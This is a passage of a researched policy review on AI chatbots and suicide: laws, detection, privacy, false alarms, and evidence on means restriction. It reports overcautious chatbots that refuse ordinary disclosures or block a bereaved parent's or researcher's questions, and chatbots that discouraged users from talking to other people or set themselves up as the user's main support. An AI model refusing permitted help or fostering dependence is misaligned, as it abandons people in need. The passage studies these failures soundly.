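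The referral counts that companies report under SB 243 will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another reports 500,000, the second may have more users in distress, a more sensitive classifier, or a classifier that wrongly flags murder mysteries. SB 243 doesn't require companies to report how many people at risk they missed or whether anyone they referred contacted the crisis service.

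According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits and data on how often suicidal ideation came up, including whether the user or the chatbot had raised it. The final law requires neither. The data would have been especially useful because it might have shown whether chatbots were making matters worse.

Under Rhode Island's law, enacted in June 2026, yearly reports go to the attorney general and include the number of times each safety protocol was activated. The law covers threats to harm other people as well as suicide and self-harm, and requires a referral as soon as the system detects any of them.

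### The chatbots these laws leave out

The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) does not require operators to detect anything. An operator breaks the law only if it directs a communication to a child knowing that the communication is intended to encourage the child to do something harmful imminently, such as self-harm. Since companies rarely know what their chatbots are saying to a particular child, the law may seldom apply, and it gives them no reason to find out. The bill's title mentions a private right of action, but its text gives the attorney general "the sole right of action".

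Elsewhere, whether a law applies depends largely on how it defines a chatbot. California and Washington cover systems that can sustain a human-like relationship over several interactions, which Gluck thinks may include general assistants even if companionship isn't their main purpose. CalMatters named ChatGPT among the products that California's SB 243 would cover. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. According to Eichen and Leong, the broadest laws are in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation.

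A law that defines chatbots narrowly leaves a serious gap if the aim is to find people at risk. OpenAI's estimate that a million or more people a week show signs of suicidal thinking comes from ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and users don't consider a chatbot's legal classification when they decide where to disclose suicidal thoughts.

### Defaults in the same laws

None of these states relies on detection alone. Eichen and Leong describe a structure they share, with a short list of rules for all users and extra protections for minors. Many of these rules are defaults.

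State laws on companion chatbots most commonly require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require reminders at that interval only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. In California and Oregon, the reminders must also tell minors to take a break.

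Washington's default most resembles means restriction. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Oregon and Connecticut require protocols against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, but their wording doesn't mention descriptions of methods.

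Some of the rules for minors deal with dependence. Oregon requires operators to prevent a companion from using rewards to maximise a minor's time with it, or from trying to make the minor feel guilty for wanting to leave. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of that state's law, included a requirement for operators to prevent companions from encouraging minors to keep things from their parents.

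### Congress and China

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted in mid-2026 that federal agencies had not issued comprehensive rules for AI in mental health, and Congress does not appear to have passed a chatbot safety law by early December. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which aims to protect children's safety and privacy and give parents more control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes another federal bill that would include mental health safeguards and require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use.

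China has gone much further towards screening. Its rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must obtain users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

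An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly brought up self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this "striking and logistically complicated". The final rules instead pass some of the work to a person who already knows the user. That person may be a good choice, but could also be the cause of the distress. Latham & Watkins' summary of the rules includes no exception for such cases.

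China's rules also contain defaults. They ban content that encourages or glorifies suicide, forbid providers to induce emotional dependence, and prohibit virtual partners and family members for minors. When a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so they may miss many people who confide in a general chatbot.

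### Can companies detect risk and protect privacy?

Hanson argues that the American laws require something that doesn't exist. Outside strictly clinical settings, Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict who intends to harm themselves. Researchers disagree about which signals are most predictive. A company told to use "evidence-based methods" therefore has to choose one without knowing whether a regulator will accept it.

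This criticism is strongest against Oregon's requirement to detect intent and weaker against the duty to respond to what a user expresses, because understanding a plain statement of suicidal plans doesn't require a predictive model. Hanson acknowledges that language models can act as a form of triage when users are explicit. But they respond inconsistently to passive or ambiguous remarks. In one test, a model treated a remark about thinking of death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. People who only hint may also be the ones who have told nobody else, so detection tends to miss the people for whom the moral argument for it is strongest.

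The conflict with privacy law is harder to avoid. To detect risk, a company has to analyse intimate conversations and may have to keep some of what it finds. Hanson points out that laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy act treat a conclusion about a user's mental state as protected health data and heavily restrict its use. Yet both states also require companies to look for suicidal users.

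Improving the detectors raises further privacy problems. Developers need realistic clinical text to train them, but removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in the federal health-privacy rules can remove context that a model needs. If developers keep that context, a powerful model may work out who wrote the text. Some newer privacy proposals would also let people withdraw consent to the use of their data. If people who use chatbots for mental health support withdraw consent more often than others, the training data will underrepresent the users whom the detectors most need to recognise.

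Hanson suggests human reviewers for cases that a model may miss, and clearer safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it follows specified steps. Human review might catch more hints, but it makes the privacy problem worse because employees would read the conversations. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposes a narrow legal defence for companies that can show good-faith compliance, including a protocol for referring users to crisis services. That would reduce the uncertainty, but if having a protocol protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to check whether the protocol works.

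Legislators could also write the exception into privacy law itself. They could let a company analyse messages for signs of suicidal thinking without separate consent, provided it uses the result only to help the user and deletes it soon afterwards. The rule would permit a basic crisis referral, because the system can respond during the chat and add one to an anonymous count for the yearly report. It would not cover calling a relative, because the company would have to know who the user is.

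## The objection to both: what false alarms and refusals cost

Some clinicians, researchers and lawyers object to both strategies because either can drive away people whom a conversation would have helped. A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide may turn away someone with no one else to talk to. If a chatbot reports its users, they may learn to keep quiet about suicidal thoughts. These critics want companies to let chatbots keep talking to people in distress and to improve how the chatbots respond.

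In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots that readily help with ordinary sadness but respond to a crisis with a refusal or a standard helpline message. They call this design "unacceptable". They argue that a crisis is the wrong time to withdraw support, and that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a template reply may not try again.

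The proposal would have chatbots copy "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders who learn to notice warning signs, listen, and connect people with care. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk and keep talking while it made a referral. It could also help the user rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would admit its limits, and recommend emergency care when necessary even if the user objected. The proposal covers only adults and older teenagers. Several of its authors worked at Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work at LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Both employers could gain if the advice were widely adopted.

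Saltz and Leibowicz reach a similar view from clinical practice. They warn that cutting off a conversation may itself harm a user in crisis by abandoning them. Clinicians don't regard "call 988" as a safety plan. A safety plan is a document that a patient and a clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Clinicians also prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider personally connects the patient with the next. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety has found this more effective than an electronic referral.

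### Does talking to a chatbot help?

Supporters of this position often cite a late-2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika, a companion app, for more than a month (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*). Thirty of them wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

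The true number might be higher, since the thirty volunteered the information. But the survey can't show that Replika saved anyone. Each student judged what they would have done without the app, which nobody can check. Students who disliked Replika had probably given it up within a month, and anyone who had died could not be surveyed. The "comparison group" was the other 976 respondents, many of whom may never have been suicidal, so they don't show what happens to suicidal students who have no chatbot.

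At the time, Replika also had a default of immediately referring users to human help, including crisis lines, if their messages contained keywords about depression, suicidal ideation or abuse. The survey is therefore poor evidence against automatic referrals, because any of the thirty students who received one still valued the conversation.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence, but on symptoms rather than suicide. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes the trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, as the most rigorous so far. Among its 210 participants, Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Therabot responded to signs of suicidal thoughts with an on-screen button for calling emergency services or a crisis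 line.

In another trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. Both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with assessment alone, with no significant difference between them. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. In a trial reported in ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks if they used a conversational AI than if they attended face-to-face group therapy.

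These results are hard to apply to people in acute danger, whom such trials tend to exclude. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people closer to this group. Its respondents were 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters of the whole sample found the conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often.

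People with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported more harm. They relied on the chatbot more and were more attached to it. They were also more likely to have had a chatbot normalise something harmful, discourage them from talking to others, or reinforce an unfounded belief. At least one of these last three things had happened to 44% of the people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year.

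The amount of use did not explain the difference. People in a worse state may prompt worse replies from a chatbot, or bad replies may have made some of them worse, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. The survey also missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots for support more than a year earlier.

The main difficulty for the keep-talking position is that the people its defenders worry about most may also be the ones a bad conversation hurts most. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot talked to her for months. Adam Raine's parents complain that ChatGPT did not end its conversations with their son. Defenders can reply that a better chatbot would have challenged hopeless thoughts and brought other people in. That may well be true, but it is a reason to improve chatbots before relying on them in a crisis.

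### How a refusal feels, and whether a referral works

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about chatbots that refuse to engage, then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt shame when the chatbot told her that her topic was inappropriate, and another felt he was losing a friend. A third said he was treated like a child when advised to see a doctor, because he already knew that doctors existed. A clinician said that giving someone only a crisis number could make them feel the AI was "hanging up on them".

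The survey ratings were milder than the comments in the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint, users gave refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Tang and colleagues took most of the examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals might have scored higher. The professionals generally still favoured referring people to human care, because they thought a chatbot's own advice in a crisis was too unpredictable.

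How people took a referral depended partly on their access to help. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided the advice had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A woman with a disability found it insensitive to be told to walk outside. She also avoided 988 because the service had once checked her location, and she worried that a call could bring the police to her door.

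It is unclear how often a referral leads anyone to seek help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved of the suggestion. But people who received this advice more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 1.86. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer, however, was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person.

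These are correlations, and the range is wide enough that a useful effect is still possible. Most participants were also already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so a referral had less to add. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a crisis line number is enough, and it suggests an easy improvement, which is to ask users who else they could talk to.

Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Their favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources, so few of them wanted the resources removed. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

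The preference for escalation was weakest among participants at higher risk. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, people without recent suicidal thoughts ranked the three replies based on resources or a handoff an average of 1.3 places higher than the three based on conversation. The gap was 0.54 places for people with recent suicidal thoughts and 0.07 for people with two or more markers of risk. A company therefore can't assume that people at higher risk will cooperate with escalation, though it may still help them, since people in a crisis may reject help that they later value.

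### How often chatbots refuse

Outright refusals seem to be uncommon in newer models, but some systems still refuse. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to engage, sent the person elsewhere without responding to the post, or gave a generic answer.

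Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five models refused almost none. People had written these posts for other readers, not a chatbot, and many were disclosures of distress with no request for anything dangerous.

The replies were not always helpful, though. Goel and colleagues also used an AI model to check each reply for 29 possible faults, including ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information and agreeing uncritically. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, between 18% and 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. Telling the models which suicide-related themes a post contained made the two most evasive models refuse less often. But it significantly increased the share of faulty replies in four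 of the eight models and did not significantly reduce it in any.

Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person find support, with different guidance for three levels of concern. The instructions significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. This is good evidence that a company doesn't have to choose between a hard stop and an unguided conversation, but the result needs testing with real users because the AI judge's ratings may differ from a suicidal person's.

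### Other people who lose an answer

A refusal can also fail people who are in no danger. Tang and colleagues interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He said such pushback made him feel watched and unsure what the company might do with his words.

False alarms and refusals hinder some people's work. A nurse writing a safety policy for a ward may need to know which hazards to remove, and a researcher may need help sorting hundreds of posts about self-harm. A novelist may want to know whether a scene treats suicide responsibly. A bereaved parent trying to understand a coroner's report may ask the same questions as a person in danger, and may find a crisis message especially painful.

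Published refusal rates for these groups are scarce, so it is hard to say how much they lose. It also depends on what the default covers. If the chatbot withholds only details of methods, the researcher can still get help with the posts and the novelist with the scene. Professionals who need more usually have textbooks and colleagues. A bereaved parent may have neither, but the chatbot could still explain how an inquest works and talk about grief. If the chatbot refuses the whole subject, all of them lose a good deal of help, with no obvious gain in safety.

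### The liability argument

Some critics blame the law for chatbots' blunt responses. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, a 2026 opinion article in Transformer, Miers and Yeh argue that more lawsuits would make chatbots worse at preventing suicide. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a student.

Miers and Yeh start from the fact that some users of any popular chatbot will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. If a company can be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, its safest course is to have as few such conversations as possible. Its chatbot will refer users to the 988 crisis line at the first mention of distress, or end the chat. The company will also invest less in detecting and helping suicidal users, because each attempt could become evidence against it. Miers and Yeh suggest legal protection for companies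 that try to help.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues from a precedent from the early internet. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court exposed an online service to greater liability because it moderated what its users posted, which gave companies a reason to moderate nothing. Congress removed that reason with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for users' posts and for good-faith moderation. Techdirt thinks a similar shield would let chatbot companies build better ways of passing users on to human professionals.

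The comparison is weaker than it looks because Prodigy's users wrote the posts, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes the replies that families are suing over. Readers of the Techdirt article also objected that a physical product that sometimes encouraged suicide would not stay on sale. A company that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to make its chatbot agreeable, and it has less reason to fix the resulting flattery if it can't be sued.

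The prediction about blunt responses can be roughly checked. In September 2026, eight months after California's law took effect, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help, almost always in its first reply. But after the user declined, 14 of the 17 offered to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies.

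OpenAI faces more than twenty lawsuits over ChatGPT, so if Miers and Yeh are right, its models should have become blunter. But when Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of two OpenAI models, the newer ones stopped making referrals about twice as quickly. The test used the models without the instructions and filters that companies may add to their apps, so ChatGPT could behave differently. Still, fear of lawsuits has not made hard stops universal.

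A narrower liability shield is easier to defend. Kaveladze and colleagues propose one for developers who can show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support, along with independent audits. It could protect a company whose chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal user, while leaving the company liable if the chatbot describes suicide methods. Miers and Yeh are concerned about supportive conversation, so such a shield would address most of their objection. Someone would still have to write the guidelines, and good evidence for what they should contain is only starting to appear.

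### What false alarms do to people

Alerts can do more damage than refusals because they bring in other people. Crisis services sometimes send the police or an ambulance without the person's consent, which counsellors call active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz report that this can be especially dangerous for minority groups who face more police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will.

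Only a minority of crisis calls lead to such rescues, but they are not rare among the most serious calls. A 2016 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 callers at imminent risk who had contacted eight American crisis centres. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of these calls. In most of the others, counsellors and callers worked out how the caller could stay safe.

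Involuntary admission saves some lives, but it may lead to deaths in borderline cases. In 2025 researchers Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy compared people in the Pittsburgh area whose doctors differed, more or less by chance, in how readily they approved admission. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. These patients were probably far more ill than most people a chatbot would flag, and the result doesn't apply to clear emergencies. Still, it suggests that a false alarm can do more harm than embarrassment.

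Schools have already tried automatic alerts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that software monitoring students' school accounts in Lawrence, Kansas, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be of no concern. In Polk County, Florida, almost 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those students may have been in real danger, and the figures don't measure how many students the alerts helped or harmed.

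In 2017, Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. The figure shows how many people such a system can reach, but not how many of those people were in danger or how the visits went.

For a teenager, the most serious false alarm might be one sent to a parent. A message about self-harm may also reveal abuse at home, or a sexuality that the parents won't accept. Even an accurate alert can make things worse if the parent is part of the problem, and the system usually can't detect this. An alert carries the same risk for an adult whose emergency contact is a violent partner.

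The British charity Samaritans ran into a related problem in October 2014 with an app called Samaritans Radar. The app scanned the tweets of anyone a user followed and alerted the user when a tweet suggested distress. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this and did not know who was receiving alerts about them. Critics pointed out that a bully could use the app to learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans withdrew it within two weeks.

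### When people stop talking

Fear of an alert can do harm even if no alert is sent. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if she went into hospital. A clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that clients had become angry when she reported their suicidal intentions, and had told her they would not tell her anything again. She could often repair the relationship over time, but she doubted that an AI could.

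Suppose talking openly to a chatbot gives suicidal users an average benefit of *b*, and an alert system adds an average benefit of *h* after subtracting the harm from false alarms. If a share *s* of these users stop disclosing because of the alerts, they lose both benefits. The alerts then do more good than harm overall only if (1 − *s*)*h* is greater than *sb*.

If one user in five goes silent, the alerts have to be worth at least a quarter as much to each remaining user as the conversation itself, and if half go silent, they have to be worth at least as much as the conversation. Nobody knows *s* for chatbots. The 21% in the survey were afraid of telling a professional, which is different from going silent with a chatbot. But if conversations do little good, as sceptics of the keep-talking position suspect, then little is lost when users go silent, and the case for alerts is stronger.

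As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no chatbot company that reported users to the police over self-harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not doing so, to respect users' privacy. Miers and Yeh think this restraint is one reason people speak candidly to chatbots, and they worry that regulation could end it.

### How safer defaults can keep the conversation open

Supporters of safer defaults can accept much of this criticism, because a chatbot can withhold dangerous information by default and still keep talking to the user. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, says that chatbots must block information about methods "every time". But she also wants them to connect users with other people, help them get through the next ten minutes, and stay in the conversation while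 they contact a crisis line. A coalition she belongs to has asked companies to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police or confinement.

This answers the complaint about abandonment, but the companies have not fully put it into practice. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's approach in early 2026 was to redirect Gemini users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if a prompt seemed very likely to concern self-harm. Consistent with this, tests by Nepal and colleagues later that year found that Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all ten refusals, but offered to continue talking in fewer than 1% of its replies and asked about the user's safety in only 2%.

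Anthropic's Claude models did almost the reverse. They usually stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user declined it, but they asked about safety in at least 90% of their replies and nearly always offered to continue. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This is a drawback of keeping the conversation going, because a chatbot in that role may replace the people it should be leading the user towards.

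Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged users to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. A better default would probably be to ask, because someone who can't afford therapy needs different help from someone who is afraid of the police.

### How alerts can do less damage

Supporters of screening can reply that alerts can be opt-in, like OpenAI's planned trusted contact feature. This avoids what went wrong with Samaritans Radar. It also reduces the danger from a violent partner, provided the user chooses the contact freely. But an opt-in alert can't help people who choose nobody. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40% of participants said they had turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 62% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, which they might expect an alert to do.

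Human review can stop some false alarms before anyone outside the company hears about them. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes using such a procedure in a mental health chatbot. A specialised service can tell its users at the start that clinicians may step in. A general chatbot with a billion users would need far more reviewers, and many of its users would not expect a stranger to read what they write.

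An alert can also be limited to a message asking a parent to check on their child, which reveals much less than a transcript and may be enough to start a conversation. It would still be dangerous in a home where any sign of distress brings punishment, so teenagers need a way to name a different adult. The mildest version, like Therabot's button, leaves the decision to the user. That removes most of the harm from false alarms, but it also gives up the main advantage of an alert, reaching someone who will not ask for help.

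### Who pays for each mistake

Each approach's errors harm different people. The table lists hard stops and narrower defaults separately because they fail in different ways.

| Approach | Who pays when the safeguard acts on someone who is not in danger | Who pays when it fails someone who is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Default that withholds methods but keeps talking | Nurses, researchers, writers and bereaved relatives, who lose some information | Users whose request the system does not recognise, or who find the information elsewhere |
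| Hard stop at any mention of suicide | Worried friends and people with passing thoughts, who lose the whole conversation | Users who do not call the crisis line and have nobody else to talk to |
| Screening with alerts to other people | Flagged users, who lose privacy and may face the police or an unsafe relative; crisis staff, who lose time | Users who only hint, or who go silent for fear of an alert; families who trust the system to warn them |
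| Conversation without alerts or firm limits | Few people, apart from those who come to rely on the chatbot more than they would like | Users whom a bad reply harms; families who might have helped if they had known |

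## Does restricting means save lives, or do people switch methods?

Much of the appeal of safer defaults comes from means restriction, and that appeal would disappear if restricting one method of suicide only changed how people died. Researchers call this possibility the substitution hypothesis. The review article *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes it as the idea that if one method is unavailable, another will replace it.

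If a restriction cuts deaths by one method by 100 a year, the total also falls by 100 as long as nobody switches methods. With partial substitution the total falls by less, and with complete substitution it stays the same because deaths by other methods rise by 100. Suicide rates also change with unemployment, publicity and much else, so researchers need to compare the total with the number of deaths there would have been without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

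### What the reviews found

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of the evidence. This umbrella review covers 20 systematic reviews, which draw on 179 separate studies from 32 countries. Fourteen of the 20 reviews looked at whether people switched to other methods or places.

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, meaning that each had at least two critical weaknesses. The most common were not registering a protocol in advance and not explaining why particular studies were left out. Several of the reviews date from before researchers were expected to register protocols. These weaknesses make a review harder to check, but they don't show that its findings are wrong.

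Two other problems are more serious. Nearly all the underlying studies are observational, so something else may have changed at the same time as the restriction. The reviews also overlap. The ten on barriers at bridges, cliffs and railways draw on just 22 studies between them, many of the same few places, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

The table summarises what Steeg and colleagues found for each type of restriction.

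| What was restricted | Reviews and studies | Deaths or poisonings by that method | Signs of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to bridges, cliffs and railway tracks | 10 reviews, 22 studies | Large falls at the sites, often of 53% to 89% | Mixed for bridges and cliffs; none found for railway platform doors, in a few studies |
| Medicines | 5 reviews, 33 studies | Fewer poisonings; mixed results on deaths | None found overall |
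| Pesticides | 9 reviews, 47 studies | Fewer deaths, especially after bans | Limited, with exceptions |
| Toxic gas, mainly from household supplies and vehicles | 6 reviews, 37 studies | Fewer deaths in most countries | Some, varying by country |
| Firearms | 6 reviews, 38 studies | Small falls, from weak studies | Unclear |
| Access to roads | 1 review, no studies | Unknown | Unknown |

Apart from the pesticide studies, almost all of this research comes from rich countries.

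The evidence on medicines is fairly encouraging. After Britain limited how much of a common painkiller shops could sell at once, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. Early studies had mixed results on deaths, but they followed people for only a year or two, and later studies found a fall. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) could compare rates before and after seven restrictions on medicines, and deaths by other methods fell or stayed level in every case.

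The evidence on firearms is weak, even though they account for more than half of American suicides. Steeg and colleagues rated five of the six firearms reviews critically low. An old review of 15 studies found them too limited to support a conclusion. A recent review of 27 studies linked restrictions to fewer suicides but noted small effects and serious flaws in the methods. Among young people, firearm suicides fell in five of six studies but total suicides did not, perhaps because few young people in those countries used guns.

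Weak evidence of an effect doesn't show that restricting guns fails, because researchers often lack good data on who owns guns, and a law may do little in a household that already has several. Lim and colleagues cite American research in which a 10% drop in gun ownership was associated with 4.2% fewer firearm suicides and 2.5% fewer suicides overall. Since guns account for just over half of American suicides, 2.5% is about what we would expect if hardly anybody switched methods. But this is a correlation, and places where gun ownership falls may differ in other ways.

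### The British gas story

In the late 1950s, British suppliers began to make household gas far less poisonous. They were not trying to prevent suicide, so the change was a natural experiment.

*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over the same years, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

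In 1963 about 2,290 people died by gas, and by 1975 the total number of suicides had fallen by about 2,020. Suicides by other methods must have risen by roughly 270, or one for every eight or nine gas deaths that disappeared. Even if the whole rise came from people switching methods, the change in the gas supply still prevented most of the deaths.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, examined suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. As the gas became less poisonous, gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, but suicides by other methods "in general increased", markedly in some groups. People often tell the story as though nobody switched methods. For example, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a 30% decline in British suicides "without compensatory increases" by other methods.

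Kreitman considered whether a change in how deaths were classified could explain the fall in suicides, and looked at deaths recorded as accidents. Kreitman concluded that the safer gas had probably caused the fall, and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have.

In *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel later re-analysed the deaths in more detail, by method, age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Overdoses rose only modestly among older men. No other method increased straight away. This looks like real substitution, but it was partial and mostly limited to overdoses among women and younger men.

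The rise in suicides by other methods may not all be due to people switching. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88 (0.70 for 1964 to 1974 alone). On this view, a worsening economy was increasing suicides, but the total didn't show it because safer gas was reducing gas suicides. Two series that both rise over time often correlate strongly, though, so these correlations don't prove that unemployment was the cause.

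### When deaths by other methods rise

Other countries also made their household gas safer, with less consistent results. Lim and colleagues compared rates before and about ten years after the change. Gas suicides fell everywhere they could calculate a rate. Deaths by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. (England and Wales count as two of the eight, although they share one set of figures.)

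A rise in deaths by other methods is easy to mistake for substitution. The table below gives death rates per 100,000 people, collected by Lim and colleagues. The last column is the change in the total rate minus the change in the rate for the restricted method.

| Place and period | Restricted | Change in deaths by that method | Change in all suicides | Change in deaths by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
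| Scotland, 1962–75 | Household gas | −4.0 | −0.9 | +3.1 |
| Netherlands, 1962–73 | Household gas | −1.4 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| West Germany, 1963–76 | Household gas | −2.2 | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| Switzerland, 1954–65 | Household gas | −1.9 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Sri Lanka, 2011–15 | Pesticides | −4.3 | −4.0 | +0.3 |

In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose more than twice as much as gas suicides fell, so even if everyone who would have used gas had switched and died, this would explain only about two-fifths of the rise. West Germany's figures show the same pattern, so something else was making suicide more common in both countries. Suicide in Switzerland was becoming less common for other reasons, so the safer gas can't explain the whole fall there.

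Scotland is the hardest case, because suicides by other methods rose a lot, though by less than gas suicides fell. The rise could be mostly people switching methods, or another background rise in suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, compared Scotland and the Netherlands with England and Wales. They thought a growing tendency to suicide in Scotland and the Netherlands had hidden the benefit of safer gas, but they could not rule out switching.

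Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. They reasoned that if everyone switched methods, any fall in suicides by the restricted method would be matched by an equal rise in suicides by other methods, and a line through the results would have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a plausible range of −0.25 to 0.14. They concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental.

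That conclusion is probably too strong. Their equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, which varied a lot for unrelated reasons. That variation pulls the slope towards zero even when many people switch. The result shows that other methods did not reliably rise when one fell, but it can't measure how many people switched.

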